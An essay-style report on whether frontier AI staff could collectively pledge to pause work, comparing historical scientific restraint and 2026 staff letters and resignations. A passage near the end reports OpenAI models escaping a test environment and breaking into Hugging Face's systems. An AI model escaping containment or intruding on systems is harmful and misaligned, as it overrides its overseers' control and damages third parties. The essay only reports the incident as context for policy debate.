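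Companies can also rewrite the policies that a red line depends on. *AI safety has 12 months left* notes that Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules. Signers could guard against this by copying the policy's current text into the contract when they sign. They could also add a general clause against evading the contract's purpose, but the vaguer the clause, the more there is to dispute.

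The third party would have to settle those disputes, usually without seeing inside the company. Staff could supply evidence, but at some risk. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees on October 1, 2026, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputes (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Whoever is right, an employee would have reason to hesitate before sending internal test results to the third party.

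Red lines about public events, such as the release of a model without a safety report, would avoid this problem but would not cover much of what worries staff now. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, describes employees who fear that the companies' internal systems are becoming too powerful ever to release safely.

A judge who ruled that a company had crossed a line would also be telling hundreds of people to quit their jobs. Most judges would want overwhelming evidence before doing that, and signers who disagreed with the ruling could stay. Managers would take this into account. If 500 people had signed and managers expected 40 percent to quit, the contract would deter the managers no more than 200 certain resignations would.

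### What signers would lose

For many staff the largest loss would be equity. Companies grant shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in stages, and people who leave usually forfeit the unvested ones. Suppose an engineer has $3 million in shares that will vest evenly over three years. Three months of leave would cost at most $250,000 in shares, plus salary, while dismissal would cost the full $3 million. A $500 bonus is trivial next to either loss. Even a 10 percent chance of dismissal would raise the average loss in shares from $250,000 to $525,000. Staff would therefore lose much less in a temporary stoppage than in a mass resignation, provided that the company takes them back.

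Some people accept such losses without any pledge. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over AI safety. He had been there for four months, and staff had to stay for six before any shares vested, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Several colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns but stayed at Anthropic, according to Curi, so not everyone who agrees with a resignation can be counted on to join it.

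The most sought-after researchers are in the strongest position. Curi reports that companies have offered the most elite packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with favourable vesting schedules. Shares that vest sooner leave researchers less to forfeit by leaving, and companies would find these people very hard to replace. Twenty of their signatures might worry managers more than several hundred from other staff, a difference an organiser would miss by counting everyone equally.

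A pledge protects its signers only if they make up a large share of the company. Lovely writes that in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. A company with thousands of staff could also dismiss 100 signers if it were willing to lose their skills, but it could hardly dismiss half of its researchers.

Secrecy is another form of protection. Members of a new union at Google DeepMind in the UK have considered "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing work that significantly improves products such as Gemini but continue with minor updates to avoid detection. Managers would find it hard to tell who was taking part, but so would the other signers, which would make the promise easy to break.

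Researchers on visas could lose their right to stay in the United States as well as their jobs. According to *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, about two thirds of the top AI talent in the country was educated abroad, mostly in China and India. Some of these people have since become citizens or permanent residents, but those on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.

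The resignation contract's proponent suggests that non-profits could hire researchers on H-1B visas, because the annual cap on those visas doesn't apply to non-profits. US law exempts only some non-profits, mainly universities, their affiliates and research institutes. But the cap is less of an obstacle than it seems, since people who already hold a visa under it can usually change employers without needing a new place. They need an employer that will file the paperwork in time, has real work for them and can pay the going wage. Hiring 100 people at $200,000 each would cost a non-profit $20 million a year in salaries, and it would have to take them all on within two months of a date it couldn't choose.

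A hardship fund for a short stoppage looks more practical. If 100 people at each of seven companies stopped work for three months and the fund paid each of them $25,000 a month, it would need $52.5 million. That is a large sum for a charity, but a donor could set it aside in advance and would spend it only if the pledge took effect. The fund would cover rent and medical bills, but not lost shares or visas. Visa holders could perhaps make a lighter promise, such as declining new capability projects while staying in their jobs.

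### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave, November 2023

OpenAI's staff came closer to a mass walkout than the staff of any other frontier AI company. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day. By Monday morning Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced that both men would join it to lead a new AI group.

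That day, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a letter to the board. They wrote that they might resign and join the Microsoft group unless all the directors stepped down and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They added that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees soon signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Three of the four directors who had removed him left.

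More than 90 percent of the staff, the same share that the bonus proposal required, signed within a day or two. So a workforce can coordinate quickly on a threat to leave, but these employees faced almost none of the things that make a restraint pledge difficult.

Microsoft's offer removed most of the fear of leaving alone. In the payoff table for two researchers, someone who refuses alone gets 0, but an OpenAI employee who left could expect a similar job at Microsoft, which had promised to match their pay. Senior managers were among the first to sign the letter, so junior staff had little reason to expect punishment. Staff also had a financial reason to sign. They had been expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, so many of them probably stood to lose more by not signing.

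The demand was also simple enough that the directors could meet it within hours, and everyone would know whether they had. Staff who want a company to stop advancing AI are asking it to give up its main business, which managers can't agree to that quickly. The May plan avoids this problem by ending the stoppage after K months whatever the company does, but the company may then choose to wait for it to end.

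Most importantly, the signers were threatening to continue the same work elsewhere. If they had all moved to Microsoft, advanced AI development might have slowed for a few weeks while they settled in. A restraint pledge requires people to stop the work, with no rival employer ready to pay them to continue it.

The letter doesn't show whether people keep such promises either. The signers wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and the board gave way before anyone had to. Some of them would surely have stayed if it hadn't. The board's decision shows that a threat can work without a formal promise, if its targets believe that enough people mean it.

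### Dissent without a pledge since September 2026

Staff at frontier AI companies have become more outspoken since then, but none seem to have publicly launched a conditional pledge between September and early December 2026. They could be organising one privately, as people who feared retaliation probably would.

When Coxon resigned in September, he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had proposed no legislation and named no project to shut down. Coxon also gave sympathetic colleagues nothing to sign. A reader at OpenAI who agreed with every word would still not have known how many others were ready to act, or what they would do.

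Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for a walkout on October 20. Its partners included the Women's March and the union National Nurses United. It invited the general public and set a date rather than a minimum number of participants, so an AI researcher who took part couldn't be sure that any colleague would too.

By late November, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the companies should halt all training of new models, according to interviews Wright describes. These people might sign a conditional pledge if one existed. *Pacing the Frontier* is still the largest joint statement from AI company staff. It ended with 1,171 signers but commits none of them to stop work. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on it that he would like AI companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government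 gets involved.

### Promises that people make alone

Some researchers have chosen a smaller promise that doesn't depend on anyone else. Leo Gao, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, describes a personal pledge not to do certain kinds of work. These include making assistants more helpful, honest and harmless, writing the documents that set out how a model should behave, and directly improving reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Gao reports never having done such work at OpenAI, despite many opportunities. The closest was research on how models come to exploit flaws in the ratings, which Gao distinguishes from making RLHF work better.

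A pledge like this needs no threshold, website or judge. The researcher also gives up far less than by resigning, keeping the job, the shares and the visa. Gao's account suggests that a person can keep such a pledge for years inside a frontier company, at least if managers have other work to offer. But when Gao declines work, the company can give it to someone else, so the pledge mostly changes what one person contributes.

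Gao's list includes RLHF and harmless assistants, which many people would call safety work. Gao's critics and supporters largely agree that RLHF improved safety and also made models more useful, which sped up the race to build them. One critic concluded that safety work can't be separated from capabilities work, and that researchers who avoid everything that might advance capabilities will also contribute little to safety.

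The same problem would affect a walkout in which staff refused everything except safety projects. A company could assign them all to RLHF, and they would spend K months improving its products. The organiser would need to decide in advance which projects counted as safety work, and a list as specific as Gao's would be a good place to start.

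## When have scientists in other fields held back together?

Physicists and biologists have tried to hold back together several times since 1939, though no group of AI researchers has yet stopped work together. The scientists wrote letters, called meetings and persuaded friends, but set no thresholds or triggers. Where their restraint lasted, it was usually because journal editors, funders or governments began to enforce it.

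### Nuclear secrets, 1939 and 1940

Early in 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split, or fission, when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, saw that if each fission released more than one neutron, the reaction could spread from nucleus to nucleus and might power a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing results on fission.

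In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first suggested secrecy, but later agreed to go along with the majority. The Columbia physicists then asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers showing that fission releases neutrons. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately.

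Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington supported the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it but doubted it would work. Joliot's group refused. They thought a bomb was many years away but nuclear power was much closer, and they feared losing the money to develop nuclear power if others published first. They also found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. A news report had also wrongly said that the Washington group had already announced the French discovery, so it no longer seemed to be secret.

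Joliot was afraid of holding back alone, like a researcher in the two-person table who expects the other to continue. But the French wrongly believed that physicists everywhere were working on the question, when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. An agreement between the two laboratories might have been enough, at least for a few months. Fermi had made matters worse two days after Szilard's first letter, when he wrote to Joliot about the race to understand fission and didn't mention secrecy.

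On April 22, 1939, *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

The Americans tried again in 1940. When Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee for help, an admiral at the meeting suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, then wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on fission before they published it. Breit's committee passed the papers round by post, released the harmless ones and held back the rest. Authors would still get credit, because their papers would carry the original date when they were eventually published. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything that American journals published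 on fission.

The war had changed many minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit's mechanism was also better. Szilard had needed every laboratory to trust every other, whereas under Breit's plan a physicist who wanted to publish anyway needed an editor's help, and the editors had already agreed to refuse it.

The secrecy probably mattered. That spring Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor, and Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish the figure. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might have changed the course of the war. But the physicists withheld only their papers and continued the research. Szilard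 and Fermi went on to work on the bomb, and hardly anyone followed Joseph Rotblat in leaving the project on grounds of conscience.

### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974 and 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford was the first to hold back. He had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned him in 1971 to object, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

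Three years later Berg led an 11-member committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), its members asked scientists worldwide to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that can copy itself. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique and were therefore offering to limit work in which they had a head start.

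The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this would be hard to prove, and biologists didn't always keep such promises. Fredrickson mentions that around the same time some researchers broke a written agreement about handling hybrid viruses. But the 1974 pause covered only two types of experiment, and the letter proposed an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do. Biologists who waited lost about seven months, the same as any rivals who also waited.

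About 150 scientists came to that meeting in February 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They spent three days arguing about how dangerous each type of experiment was. On the last evening, lawyers told them how courts might hold them liable for accidents, which made many of them keener to agree on rules of their own. The next day they voted to resume work with safeguards that grew stricter with the risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened microbes that couldn't survive outside them. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. Two of them, Cohen and James Watson, had signed the letter that began the pause.

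The day after the meeting ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for all federally supported laboratories. NIH funded much of the field, so a biologist who ignored the rules now risked losing grants as well as colleagues' respect. The restrictions weren't substantially relaxed until the end of 1978.

The rules didn't bind private companies, but there was hardly an industry yet. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first genetic engineering companies, in 1976. If the biologists had waited five years to call their meeting, they would have had to persuade investors too.

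### Was Asilomar too narrow?

*CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the Asilomar scientists reduced a large public question to the risks they knew best. They discussed how to stop dangerous microbes escaping from laboratories but kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. They also didn't consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, such as crops, which people around the world then fought over for decades. The scientists who wrote the rules stood to gain from lenient ones. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

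Some biologists made the same complaint at the time. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

One of the few non-scientists at Asilomar gives a reply in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). Twenty-five years after the conference, this participant brought back many of its original leaders, along with historians, ethicists and officials. The group concluded that Asilomar had succeeded only because its organisers deliberately limited it to safety. That seems plausible, since the scientists only just managed to agree on containment before lunch on the last day and would surely not have settled patents and ethics as well.

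This explains how the scientists reached agreement, but it doesn't show that they should have decided alone, and in the end they didn't. Several towns held hearings on the research, Congress debated bills to control it, and NIH added a few public representatives to its committee. A narrow pause can give the public time for a wider debate, but someone has to make sure the debate happens before the work resumes.

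Other critics think the scientists were too cautious. The historian Luis Campos, quoted in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, says one common view is that Asilomar needlessly disrupted research. None of the feared accidents had happened by 1991, but Fredrickson argues that it is unfair to judge the meeting by what people learned later. The safest way to find out whether the experiments were dangerous was to start them carefully.

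### Gene-edited babies, 2015 to 2019

CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing genes, made it realistic to alter human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit. In January 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, held a meeting in Napa, California, that she modelled on Asilomar, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. In March a group including Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, called for a worldwide moratorium on making such changes in people. As with the 1974 letter, a few prominent scientists made the request and hoped everyone else would comply.

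In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. He had raised the money himself and evaded oversight. Several American scientists had known about his plans, but none warned the public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

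The 2015 statement failed to stop He Jiankui partly because it applied to so many people. Berg's letter concerned a small field that depended heavily on NIH, whereas many fertility clinics had the skills to implant an edited embryo. Outsiders might not find out until a child was born, and colleagues who did know had no agreed place to report it.

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 others, including Berg, called in *Nature* for governments, rather than individual scientists, to commit to a moratorium on using gene editing to create genetically modified children. The ban would last for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that a country could allow a particular use only after announcing its plans and consulting other countries. Governments didn't adopt the plan together, but some acted alone. China made it a crime in 2021 to implant an edited embryo, and the US Congress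 had already barred the country's drug regulator from considering trials of the procedure.

He Jiankui's breach seriously wronged three children and their parents, but other scientists still had reason to hold back. If anything, the outrage probably made them more cautious. But a single breach could do far more damage with a technology that can spread by itself.

### Mirror life since 2024

The biologists whose example inspired the May 2026 pledge plan were worried about mirror bacteria. These would contain mirror-image molecules that immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria might not recognise, so they could spread unchecked through people, animals and crops. In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous (WHO, *Questions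 and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). The J. Craig Venter Institute says that several of the 38 had themselves hoped to create mirror bacteria.

Some of the campaigners write in Think Global Health that, as far as they know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. In February 2025, at a meeting marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life.

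Funders have acted faster than governments. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that wanted to build mirror cells, but that several American funders now refuse to support such work. The UK's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, and in March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

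These recommendations are not binding. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (BBC Science Focus, July 2026) said that a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the sale of mirror DNA were under consideration. Neither it nor Ireland reports a national law against creating mirror life or a journal that refuses to publish the work.

Scientists have so far given up little by holding back on mirror life. It is probably 10 to 30 years away, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as longer-lasting drugs, without it. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that mirror bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous". Few people would gain from continuing while others stopped, so scientists have only a weak form of the temptation that makes restraint a prisoner's dilemma.

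Scientists' restraint will be tested harder by the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that builds proteins in a cell. It could make those drugs easier to manufacture, but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror bacterium. Oehm wants to set the limit well short of the final danger, so that a small breach wouldn't put the world at risk. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist who makes mirror molecules, is one of several scientists who consider a broad moratorium on early research premature, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026). David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would be as dangerous as the warning suggests.

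Support for a ban may also be weaker among people other than those who signed. In a survey of professionals described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, 27 percent wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31 percent opposed a ban and 42 percent were unsure. But 80 percent thought governments should already be considering rules.

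### How frontier AI compares

Ord (2022) warns against assuming that another technology will follow the history of the atomic bomb, and four cases can't prove which conditions matter most. But the cases show where AI researchers would find it easier or harder to hold back together.

| Case | People to persuade | Could others see a breach? | Control by funders or others | Commercial stakes | Rivalry between states |
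|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories | Yes, on publication | Little | Hopes of nuclear power | Intense |
| Fission, 1940 | American physicists and editors | Yes, before publication | Strong, through journals | Low | Intense |
| Recombinant DNA | A small field | Usually, on publication | Strong, through NIH | Low at first | Low |
| Edited babies | Many laboratories and clinics | Often only after a birth | Weak | Moderate | Low |
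| Mirror life | A small field | Partly | Growing | Low for organisms, higher for molecules | Low so far |
| Frontier AI | A few companies with thousands of staff | Often not | Weak | Very high | High |

Frontier AI is concentrated in a few companies, which should make it easier for researchers to hold back together. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that a "very tiny number of people" did recombinant DNA work in 1975, and that this made it possible to keep the work under control. AI company staff often know people at rival firms, but these companies employ thousands of people, so an organiser would have to persuade far more people than Berg did.

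A breach would be harder to detect in AI than it was in physics in 1940. Physicists wanted to publish, so editors could catch a breach, but an AI company can train a model and use it internally without telling anyone. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell what is running in them.

AI companies also have no equivalent of NIH. Their money comes from investors and customers, who mostly want faster progress. The firms that supply advanced chips may be the closest equivalent to Breit's editors, since every developer needs their chips. But these firms would lose revenue by withholding chips, while the editors gave up very little by delaying a paper.

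The Asilomar meeting took place before genetic engineering was an industry, whereas AI researchers would be asking for restraint after their industry had made many of them rich. Boyer and Cohen gave up a few months' lead on some experiments, a small loss compared with the shares an AI engineer could forfeit by walking out.

It is also harder to say what AI researchers should stop doing. Biologists can make mirror proteins without making mirror bacteria, and in 1974 they could postpone two types of experiment while continuing with others. In AI, the same general abilities often make a model both useful and dangerous. AI researchers could still copy the 1974 pause by choosing a few types of work, such as training runs above a certain size, and setting a date to review the decision.

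Rivalry between states would make a worldwide pause difficult, but it might make secrecy easier. In 1940 American physicists stopped publishing because of the threat from Germany, and they then helped their own government build the bomb. AI researchers who fear China might likewise agree to keep their methods secret while their companies kept developing AI without slowing down.

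## What have letters, petitions and resignations by AI staff achieved?

AI researchers have no journal editors or public funders to enforce restraint, so they have mostly written letters to their employers and governments, and a few have resigned publicly. Some of these protests changed what a company did, though the best-known victory, at Google in 2018, lasted less than seven years.

### Google, OpenAI and the Pentagon

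In March 2018 news reports revealed that Google was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. About 4,000 eventually signed the letter, nearly 5 percent of the workforce, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that violated international norms.

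Google still completed the contract and said it would go on working with the armed forces in other areas. Other companies took over the work on Maven, so the protest mainly changed who did it. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would comply with the principles. But the principles staff had won were company policy, which Google could rewrite without asking them, and in February 2025 it removed the passage that ruled out weapons.

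In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, gathered signatures for a more demanding pledge. More than 2,400 people and about 160 companies and organisations promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The promise took effect on signing, however many others signed, and nobody checked whether signers kept it. Most of them had never planned to build such weapons, so they gave up little.

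DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis signed the pledge on autonomous weapons. In 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing Google's new principles, which dropped a general ban on weapons work. That change doesn't by itself break the pledge, but the pledge evidently didn't stop Google from loosening its policy. The signers also asked governments for laws against autonomous weapons, and there is still no binding treaty.

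In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. The signers thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company give in by using its fear that the others would. The companies faced the same problem as the two researchers, and the signers tried to solve it by showing each company that staff at the other wanted to refuse too. But the staff couldn't commit their employers. Within days OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Meanwhile, the government moved to cut Anthropic off from federal work.

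In April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, because neither they nor the public could see how the armed forces used the company's models on secret networks. Soon afterwards Google agreed a deal with the Pentagon for classified work.

The 600 signatories were well under 1 percent of Google's workforce, a far smaller share than signed in 2018. Refusing had also become riskier for the company. In 2018 Google gave up one small contract, but in 2026 the government had just punished a rival for refusing, and OpenAI had already agreed. It is hard to know whether 4,000 signatures would have been enough this time. Some of DeepMind's UK staff have since turned to a union instead.

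### A request that employers could support

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement addressed to the US government and published on July 28, 2026, says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society may therefore need the option to buy time, it argues, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signers ask the government to support an international effort to build those tools, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

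Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 by August 2.

Signers could remain anonymous, and nearly a quarter did on the first day, but the public list still gave their employer. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) described the signatories as verified. It is unclear how the organisers checked them, but the organisers knew some of the people behind the pseudonyms. An OpenAI researcher known online as roon reported signing with a real name, which the organisers replaced with the nickname.

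Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, but they had already been moving in this direction. Axios reported that in early June Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Altman also said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. So the statement was partly a staff petition and partly an appeal by the companies, and their endorsement is weak evidence that staff can change an employer's mind.

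Meta was more divided. On the day its chief scientist's signature appeared, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Hardly anyone from xAI signed.

Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, 235 companies published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI later signed that letter too. The two requests don't strictly contradict each other, but pacing AI development would be much harder if anyone could download the most capable models and build on them.

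### How many of the staff signed?

The researcher Andrew Trask estimated on the evening of July 28 that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the figures, thought a much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed.

Trask divided the number of names on the website by each company's headcount on LinkedIn, which includes non-technical staff and depends on people keeping their profiles up to date. If half of Anthropic's 5,567 people did technical work, and all 546 signers were among them, about 20 percent of technical staff would have signed. The true figure would be a little lower, because the signers include a recruiter and an account executive.

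The Google figure has a different fault. Trask compared the signers with the staff of DeepMind alone, but the organisers listed most of them only under "Google", and at least one is a security officer from Google Cloud. Fewer than 1.9 percent of DeepMind's staff must therefore have signed, if the LinkedIn total is about right.

Even an accurate percentage of staff who signed would give only the minimum share who agreed. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared a manager's reaction, disliked one sentence or never seen the statement. Nine in ten people at Anthropic didn't sign, although their chief executive did and the company supported the request, so inattention was probably a large part of the reason.

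### Wording that many people could sign

Mowshowitz praised the organisers for asking for preparation rather than immediate action, for writing of "pacing" instead of a pause or a shutdown, and for not spelling out how bad the worst outcome could be. These choices let people sign for very different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, hopes the new tools of governance won't become excessive.

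Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, reviewed the text clause by clause and found it decent "by the standards of 2024" but too soft. The statement opens by saying that AI could dramatically improve the future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts are arguing over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed like this about its safety. Soares also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which a politician might take to mean that models sometimes break into other companies' computers, while some signers meant human extinction. Better security and oversight might solve the first problem, but Soares doubts that they would do much against machines far more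 intelligent than people.

Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too gentle but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because a blunter text would have lost signatures. That is probably true, but the organisers gave up clarity to get those signatures. The long list of names shows that people at rival companies want the means to slow down, but not how many of them would use those means today or what danger would persuade the rest.

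A letter is still an easy way to reveal agreement. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because it would help to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A view is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. The letter makes each researcher only slightly more confident that others would join a refusal, because signers risked so little. A researcher who sees 500 colleagues on the list learns that they want a government programme, but learns little about how many would turn down their next assignment.

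The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky put a related complaint to the leaders who had signed: "It is their company. They could just stop." A company that stops alone may fall behind, as the statement itself points out, but it can still stop for a while. OpenAI paused training after its models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Executives who signed could have said how long they would pause alone, or which rivals would have to join them before they paused for longer. Ordinary employees had much less power to do this.

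### Washington's response

The US government doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly or begun the international effort its signatories requested. Officials already had some power over the pace of releases. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. But a company can keep training while it waits for permission to release a model, and American officials can't hold back Chinese models this way.

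The clearest response came in September, after Amodei published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. President Trump said that people were exaggerating the dangers and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, in effect denied that the companies had a collective action problem when he told them that they could slow down whenever they liked and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

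On September 29 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to set up internal safety controls, hire an independent auditor to test them and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord, these steps might later become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Audits might make a future slowdown easier to check, but as reported the accord has no way to pace development and binds nobody outside the United States.

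Some members of Congress were more receptive. Representative Ted Lieu linked the July statement to a proposed AI "kill switch" bill. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development and tell the government to seek international agreements. The bill goes much further than what the signers had jointly called for, and Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, was unsure that it had much chance of passing Congress.

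### Jacob Coxon and the other resignations

Several researchers resigned publicly in 2026. On February 9 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, released a farewell letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that Sharma didn't give a specific reason for leaving. Two days later Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a newspaper article about its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew (2026), OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig feared that the need for revenue would gradually weaken those promises. Two co-founders of xAI left the same week, apparently on friendly terms, so not every departure should be counted as a protest.

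Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 7 reached far more people. Coxon's post had 159 million views within three days, by Newton's count. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon believed that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted themselves more than their rivals. Coxon had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier.

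The resignation's message wasn't new. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings had little effect, but that by September the Hugging Face attack and AI's advances in mathematics had made people more receptive.

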